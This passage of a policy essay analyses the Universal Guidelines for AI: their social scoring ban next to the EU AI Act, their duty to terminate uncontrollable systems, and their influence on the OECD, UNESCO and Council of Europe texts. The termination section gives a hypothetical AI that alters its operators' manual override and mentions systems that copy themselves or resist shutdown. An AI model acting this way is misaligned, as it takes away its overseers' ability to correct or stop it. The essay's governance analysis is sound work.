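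The bigger difference is in scores with a single purpose. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, as summarised by the Future of Privacy Forum, give the examples of a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from a spouse's nationality or from social media activity, and an insurer that uses a customer's bank spending to refuse life insurance. The UGAI ban would not apply to either, because the welfare score serves only one purpose and the insurer isn't a government. Judging by the Dutch cases, fraud scores are also the kind that European governments have built. The UGAI's fairness and data quality duties might still apply, but they require an argument about what is unfair or irrelevant, which principle 11 was meant to avoid.

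The EU approach is less certain because regulators must decide case by case whether two contexts are "unrelated" and whether a penalty is disproportionate. The Commission leaves ordinary credit scoring outside the ban if it relies on relevant financial data, along with car insurance priced by how people drive. But a credit score can become illegal if the lender adds unrelated personal characteristics.

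The social scoring ban survived the 2026 revision of the AI Act. Companies that breach Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover, according to Pingen (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum dates the enforcement provisions to 2 August 2025, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported the Commission as saying that enforcement of the bans would begin a year later. National authorities, the Commission's AI Office and the EDPS share enforcement, so they may have started at different times.

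Regulators have been slow to use these powers. The Future of Privacy Forum knew of no action under the social scoring ban when it published its analysis. In September 2026 the Danish digital agency announced that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). These inspections appear to have covered telemarketing among other industries, and there is no sign that they involved social scoring.

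The revision did weaken the other check that the drafters of the UGAI had counted on, the regulation of private scores. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management, transparency and human oversight. These were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Until then, people with a complaint about a private credit score must rely mainly on the GDPR and consumer credit law.

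### The duty to terminate

Principle 12 obliges an institution that has set up an AI system to shut it down if human control "is no longer possible". In the October draft, the duty applied if the institution "will lose control of the system". The revision moved the duty from before the loss of control to after it, and changed the test from the institution's control to human control.

Suppose a water company uses an AI system to run its pumps. On Monday its engineers discover that the system is altering the software behind their manual override, which will stop working by Friday. The draft requires the company to shut the system down on Monday, because the company will lose control of it. The final text lets the company keep the system running until human control is no longer possible, and by then the engineers may be unable to shut it down. If the threat instead comes from criminals who are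 about to lock the company out and run the pumps themselves, the draft still requires a shutdown, but the final text, read literally, does not, because humans would still be in control.

The final wording is worse in both cases. Its one advantage is that a loss of control is easier to observe than to predict, and a company that wanted to keep its system running could always deny that it "will" lose control. The drafters could have avoided both problems by requiring shutdown once an institution can no longer be confident of keeping control.

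The Universal Guidelines also leave out most of what an institution would need to apply the duty. The principle gives no test of control, so it is unclear whether the duty applies when an operator can stop a system but not correct it, or can correct it only after an hour of damage. No outside body decides whether control has been lost, so the decision falls to the institution, which may lose a valuable product if it admits that it has. The principle also sets no deadline and makes no allowance for systems whose sudden shutdown would itself hurt people, for example by cutting off water to the water company's customers.

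*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that a workable limit must be precise enough to test. If necessary, policymakers can mark out what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then narrow the grey area between them. The post also argues that developers should have to prove before deployment that their systems will stay within the limit, because punishment afterwards cannot undo an irreversible loss of control. According to the post, developers of large language models probably could not provide such proof at present. By this standard, principle 12 applies too late, because it takes effect only after control has been lost.

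A more basic objection is that an institution may be unable to shut down a system that humans no longer control. The system might have copied itself elsewhere, or the institution might have published it for anyone to download. If control includes the ability to switch a system off, the duty is contradictory, because it begins only when nobody can fulfil it.

The best reply is that a duty to shut a system down implies a duty to keep the means of doing so, because an institution that builds a system without a reliable off-switch cannot comply. On this reading, "control" means the ability to direct what a system does, which an institution can lose while still being able to cut the power. The Public Voice gives this reading some support in the memorandum, where it says the obligation "presumes that systems must remain within human control". The assessment principle also supports it, since an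 institution that found no dependable way to stop a dangerous system should not deploy it. The reply would be stronger if the drafters had stated this requirement, because an off-switch that works at launch may not work after several updates.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which civil society groups launched in September 2025 and Rotenberg signed, gives the example of a ban on developing AI systems "that cannot be immediately terminated" if humans lose meaningful control of them. It credits the UGAI for the idea. The ban would move the duty from the moment of failure to the design stage and require that immediate termination be possible. However, the campaign does not formally endorse any of its examples, and it leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

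*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) goes further. The Future of Life Institute announced it on 4 March 2026 on behalf of a coalition of faith groups, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners that had ratified its 33 principles in New Orleans, according to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. CAIDP endorsed the declaration, which takes some of its language from Asilomar, including the line about humans choosing how and whether to delegate decisions.

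The declaration fills several gaps in principle 12. It describes meaningful control as the authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe and override AI systems, which is a start on a test for control but not yet a test. Under the declaration, powerful systems must have mechanisms that let operators "promptly shut them down", and developers must not design systems that can resist shutdown or replicate themselves. If it is not obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, the declaration calls for independent review before development begins, but it doesn't name a reviewer.

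The declaration does not specify when anyone must use the off-switch. A company could install one, lose the ability to direct its system and leave it running without breaking the shutdown clause, although it would violate the general requirement that humans stay in control. The UGAI require institutions to shut down a system that humans can no longer control, but do not require them to build an off-switch.

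## Influence on later AI principles and laws

In 2023, for the fifth anniversary of the UGAI, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) claimed that national laws and international AI policies had adopted many of the twelve principles. It did not name any of these laws or trace any of their clauses to the UGAI. A government can require fairness or transparency without knowing about the UGAI, so the claim needs evidence that the guidelines influenced these laws and policies.

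The best evidence that the UGAI influenced a later text would be a citation in that text or its drafting papers. Evidence that Rotenberg or his colleagues helped draft it is weaker, because they could have promoted the UGAI without anyone accepting it. Similar wording alone is the weakest evidence, since both texts may have borrowed from an older law. The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines credits the UGAI by name, but it is a campaign document that Rotenberg signed, and it does not bind governments.

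### Shared sources and common principles

The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners adopted its *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) on the day The Public Voice released the UGAI. The French and Italian data protection authorities and the EDPS wrote the declaration. Its six principles cover fairness and human rights, accountability, transparency, responsible design, the rights of individuals, and the reduction of unlawful bias.

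Much of this resembles the UGAI. Both texts call for assessing a system's effects, explaining how it works and using accurate data. But the commissioners kept a limit on data reuse, which the UGAI's drafters had deleted from their October draft. The commissioners also followed the GDPR's right on automated decisions, and wanted people to be able to challenge a decision wherever that right does not apply. The UGAI do not mention a right to challenge decisions.

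The declaration doesn't ban government scoring or secret profiling, and it imposes no duty to shut a system down. Its closest provisions recognise the need for "boundaries on certain uses" and call for information that enables "overall human control".

The resemblance between the declaration and the UGAI is poor evidence that either influenced the other. European data protection law is enough to explain most of what they share, and the declaration lacks the UGAI's most distinctive principles. Some borrowing was still possible, because the October draft had been circulating for two weeks and Buttarelli, whose office co-wrote the declaration, signed the UGAI.

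Surveys of AI principles show how common the shared themes were. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents and found transparency in 73 and justice or fairness in 68. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 documents, including the UGAI. All 36 addressed fairness, 94% transparency, 81% safety and security, and 69% human control of technology. The paper also had a category for verifiability and replicability, so the replicability requirement that the UGAI's drafters removed did appear in other documents.

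Neither survey had a separate category for a ban on general-purpose scores or a duty to terminate a system. Other documents may have contained these provisions, but they were not among the common themes. Limits on government scoring and shutdown requirements in later texts are therefore worth examining as possible signs of the UGAI's influence, whereas a call for fairness is almost no evidence of it.

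### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD AI Principles are the most important test of the UGAI's influence because The Public Voice had its best access at the OECD. In October 2018 CSISAC planned to propose adding the UGAI to the references for the OECD's AI policy work. The OECD had already formed an expert group to work out what its principles should cover. According to the OECD, the group had more than 50 members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The UGAI was well timed because it came out early in this process.

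The OECD lists Rotenberg and Suso Baleato, CSISAC's secretary, as the two CSISAC representatives in the group. Baleato and Konstantinos Karachalios, who represented the IEEE, had both signed the UGAI as individuals. Pam Dixon attended from the World Privacy Forum, which had also signed. The UGAI therefore had at least four likely supporters in the group, which also included government officials, trade unionists, academics and staff from IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI, none of which had signed.

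Wonki Min, the South Korean vice-minister who chaired the group, later joined CAIDP's board and signed the UGAI when CAIDP reopened them for signature in 2023. His signature suggests he approved of the text, but it came more than four years after the group finished.

Rotenberg also promoted the UGAI to senior officials at an OECD meeting in Paris on 19 November 2018. EPIC reported that he urged member countries to endorse the guidelines. His written remarks don't include this request, though he may have made it when he spoke. In the remarks, he called the ban on unitary scoring "perhaps the most important principle", pointed to China's social credit system and said that the OECD "must address the urgency of this challenge".

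OECD member states adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019. It contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for governments. The preamble lists earlier OECD instruments, including the 1997 cryptography guidelines, the subject of The Public Voice's first campaign. It does not list the UGAI, and mentions outside work only in a general reference to governmental and non-governmental forums. Any proposal CSISAC may have made did not lead to a citation in the Recommendation.

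The strongest sign of influence is the phrase "human determination", the name of the UGAI's second principle. In its 2019 recommendation, the OECD told those who develop or operate AI to adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", whereas the GDPR's term is "human intervention". Rotenberg and Baleato belonged to the expert group, so they probably influenced the wording, although the recommendation does not show who proposed it. But the OECD did not make human determination a right, and offered it only as one example of a safeguard, for use where the context made it appropriate.

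Under the 2019 text, people harmed by a decision would also get information on its "factors" and "logic". The UGAI's transparency principle uses the same two words together. This overlap is weaker evidence of influence because the GDPR already required information about the logic of some automated decisions.

The OECD revised the principles in May 2024. The current text compares with the UGAI as follows.

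| UGAI principle | Closest provision in the current OECD text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Plain information on data sources, factors, processes or logic, "where feasible and useful" | The OECD text also supports people who want to challenge an output |
| Human determination | "Human agency and oversight" as an example of a safeguard | No individual right to a human decision |
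| Assessment and accountability | Risk management at each phase of a system's life | No requirement to evaluate a system before deploying it, or to abandon a dangerous project |
| Data quality | Traceability of datasets, processes and decisions | No duty to ensure that data is relevant |
| Secret profiling | Making people aware that they are interacting with AI | No ban |
| Unitary scoring | None | No limit on government scores |
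| Termination | Mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a system | No duty to use them |

The OECD left out the principle on scoring, which Rotenberg had told its members was perhaps the most important. The omission may have had more to do with the type of document than with scoring, since the recommendation sets out values and policies and doesn't prohibit any use of AI. The 2024 revision replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", which removed the clearest trace of the UGAI.

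The same revision brought the OECD closer to the UGAI on termination. The OECD now calls for mechanisms to ensure that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". This provision applies at an earlier sign of trouble than the UGAI's termination principle, and it explicitly calls for a working off-switch, which is only implicit in the UGAI. But the OECD calls for these mechanisms only "as appropriate".

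That is not enough to credit the UGAI with the new clause. The OECD attributes the 2024 revision to technological and policy developments, including generative AI, and does not mention the UGAI. By then many people worried about losing control of AI, and the two clauses share no distinctive wording.

On the day of the 2019 adoption, EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) claimed a "key role" for both CSISAC and the Public Voice project. The membership list is evidence of a role, but not of a key one, because business, trade unions and technical organisations also had seats, and an OECD committee of government representatives developed and approved the draft after the group finished. EPIC's announcement also quoted Rotenberg's call in the New York Times for democratic countries to establish "red lines for certain AI applications", which the new principles did not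 include.

Michael Dukakis, the former governor of Massachusetts, also distinguished the UGAI from the OECD principles in his foreword to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020). He wrote that civil society and computer scientists had urged the OECD "to go further", and gave the UGAI's positions on scoring and shutdown as examples. Even a supporter like Dukakis, then, saw the UGAI as an alternative to the OECD principles as well as a possible source for them.

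The OECD principles have had a much wider reach. The G20 drew on them for its own AI principles in June 2019, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. CAIDP, which promotes the UGAI, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) that, out of hundreds of ethical frameworks, "only the OECD/G20 Principles have significantly shaped" national policies and practices. That finding is hard to reconcile with CAIDP's claim, in the same year, that many UGAI principles had entered national law. Both can be true if the UGAI influenced national law through the OECD, but then their influence was limited to what the OECD accepted.

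### UNESCO, the White House and the Council of Europe

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It states that governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. This is broader than the UGAI's ban, which covers only general-purpose scores by national governments. The Recommendation also includes a principle called "human oversight and determination", which shares the unusual term "determination" with the UGAI.

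UNESCO could have taken the term from the OECD, whose principles were two years old by then. Moez Chakchouk, a UNESCO assistant director-general, had served with Rotenberg on the OECD's expert group. That is a possible connection, but it isn't evidence that he passed anything on. By 2021 social scoring was also a familiar concern, and the European Commission had proposed banning it that April. Of the later international documents, the UNESCO text is the closest to the UGAI on scoring, but the case for influence rests on wording.

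The recommendation is not binding. UNESCO promotes it through a readiness assessment, which reviews a country's laws, institutions and technical capacity. *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) lists 15 countries that had completed one, including the Netherlands, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia.

The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg had promoted the UGAI in their article on the planned bill a year earlier. The Blueprint said that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", and that a person should consider their case if a system failed or made an error, or if they wanted to appeal. This is close to the explanatory memorandum's reading of human determination, but the Blueprint's provision for appeals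 also covers cases where the system has not failed.

The Blueprint also said that testing and monitoring should be able to lead to a decision not to deploy a system or to remove it from use. The UGAI's assessment principle has the same purpose, but the idea is also common in ordinary product safety, so the overlap does not show that the Blueprint drew on the UGAI. The Blueprint was a policy paper and never had the force of law. The Trump administration has since changed direction. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) described the administration's policy as one of "AI dominance" and deregulation.

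Unlike the UGAI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries must assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. But the treaty does not itself ban secret profiling or government scoring. Each country may also choose whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to companies or deal with the private sector by other means.

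CAIDP took part in this process. According to Rotenberg, it helped draft the treaty and campaigned for it, and NGOs successfully fought to keep private companies within its scope. The treaty does cover companies, but the choice of means limits that victory. Civil society was also far from the strongest party. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study from a Berlin policy institute, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the discussions. CAIDP's participation makes some influence on the treaty plausible, but it is not evidence that the UGAI shaped a particular clause.

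Yoder and Randolph wrote in May 2025 that the treaty had gone into force, but a year later Rotenberg was still asking whether enough countries would ratify it for that to happen. He counted 45 signatories, apparently including each EU member state, although the EU signed as a single party.

### Keeping the guidelines in use

EPIC began promoting the UGAI to governments three days after the launch. The US National Science Foundation had requested views on the government's strategic plan for AI research, and EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018) asked the foundation to adopt the guidelines formally and enforce them in the funding, research and deployment of AI. The foundation could have enforced the guidelines by making compliance a condition of its grants.

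The comments also filled some gaps in the UGAI. EPIC wanted developers to publish the results of their assessments so that outsiders could look for unknown biases, and it extended transparency to the data and the people behind a decision. It called for research on how to judge whether humans had lost control, a question the termination principle leaves open. EPIC was more moderate on risk than the memorandum, proposing benchmarks to show when a system no longer had "an acceptable benefit-cost ratio" rather than stopping any project with substantial risks. These additions never became part of the UGAI.

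EPIC also published an *AI Policy Sourcebook*, a collection of AI policy documents that placed the UGAI beside the OECD principles. CAIDP published a 2025 edition, which Rotenberg co-edited, according to CAIDP's *Spring 2026 Research Group* (2026). Such a reference book helps officials and students find the text, but the editor who chose to include the UGAI had helped write it.

Rotenberg left EPIC in 2020 and founded CAIDP, initially as a project of the Michael Dukakis Institute. Promoting the UGAI is first on CAIDP's list of goals. Its board includes Kisselburgh and Stuart Russell, one of the prominent AI control researchers who had not signed the guidelines in 2018.

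CAIDP's main publication is an annual index that ranks countries on their AI policies. The 2026 edition covers 90 countries and scores them on 12 metrics, which Rotenberg listed in his May 2026 presentation. The metrics include endorsing and implementing the OECD principles, implementing the UNESCO recommendation, endorsing the Council of Europe treaty, and endorsing AI privacy guidance. No metric mentions the UGAI. Yoder and Randolph wrote that the guidelines "figure prominently" in CAIDP's evaluations, but a country can apparently earn a top score without endorsing them. The algorithmic transparency metric overlaps with the UGAI's first principle, but no metric is specific to its principles on scoring or termination.

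Governments can adhere to an OECD recommendation or sign a treaty, and CAIDP can check whether they have done so. The UGAI have no such procedure for states, so CAIDP instead uses the guidelines' ideas in its advice. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) recommends human oversight throughout a system's life, "including a Termination Obligation". The capitalised term comes from the UGAI, but this is not independent support for the guidelines, since Rotenberg helped draft them and runs CAIDP.

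In March 2023 CAIDP filed a complaint about OpenAI with the FTC, as EPIC had done about HireVue. CAIDP described GPT-4 as biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, and asked the FTC to investigate and to halt further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models. That July, news organisations reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI's handling of personal data and its chatbot's false statements about people. The timing is consistent with CAIDP's account of its influence, but complaints about both problems were already widespread. The FTC did not halt the releases, and OpenAI went on to release more capable models.

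The UGAI reopened for signature that autumn, and by 17 November 2023 CAIDP listed nearly 120 new individual signatories and counted 41 countries. More of the new signatories came from Africa and South Asia than in 2018, but few were as well known as the first signatories, and at least 16 gave CAIDP as their affiliation. The 2023 list contains no organisations.
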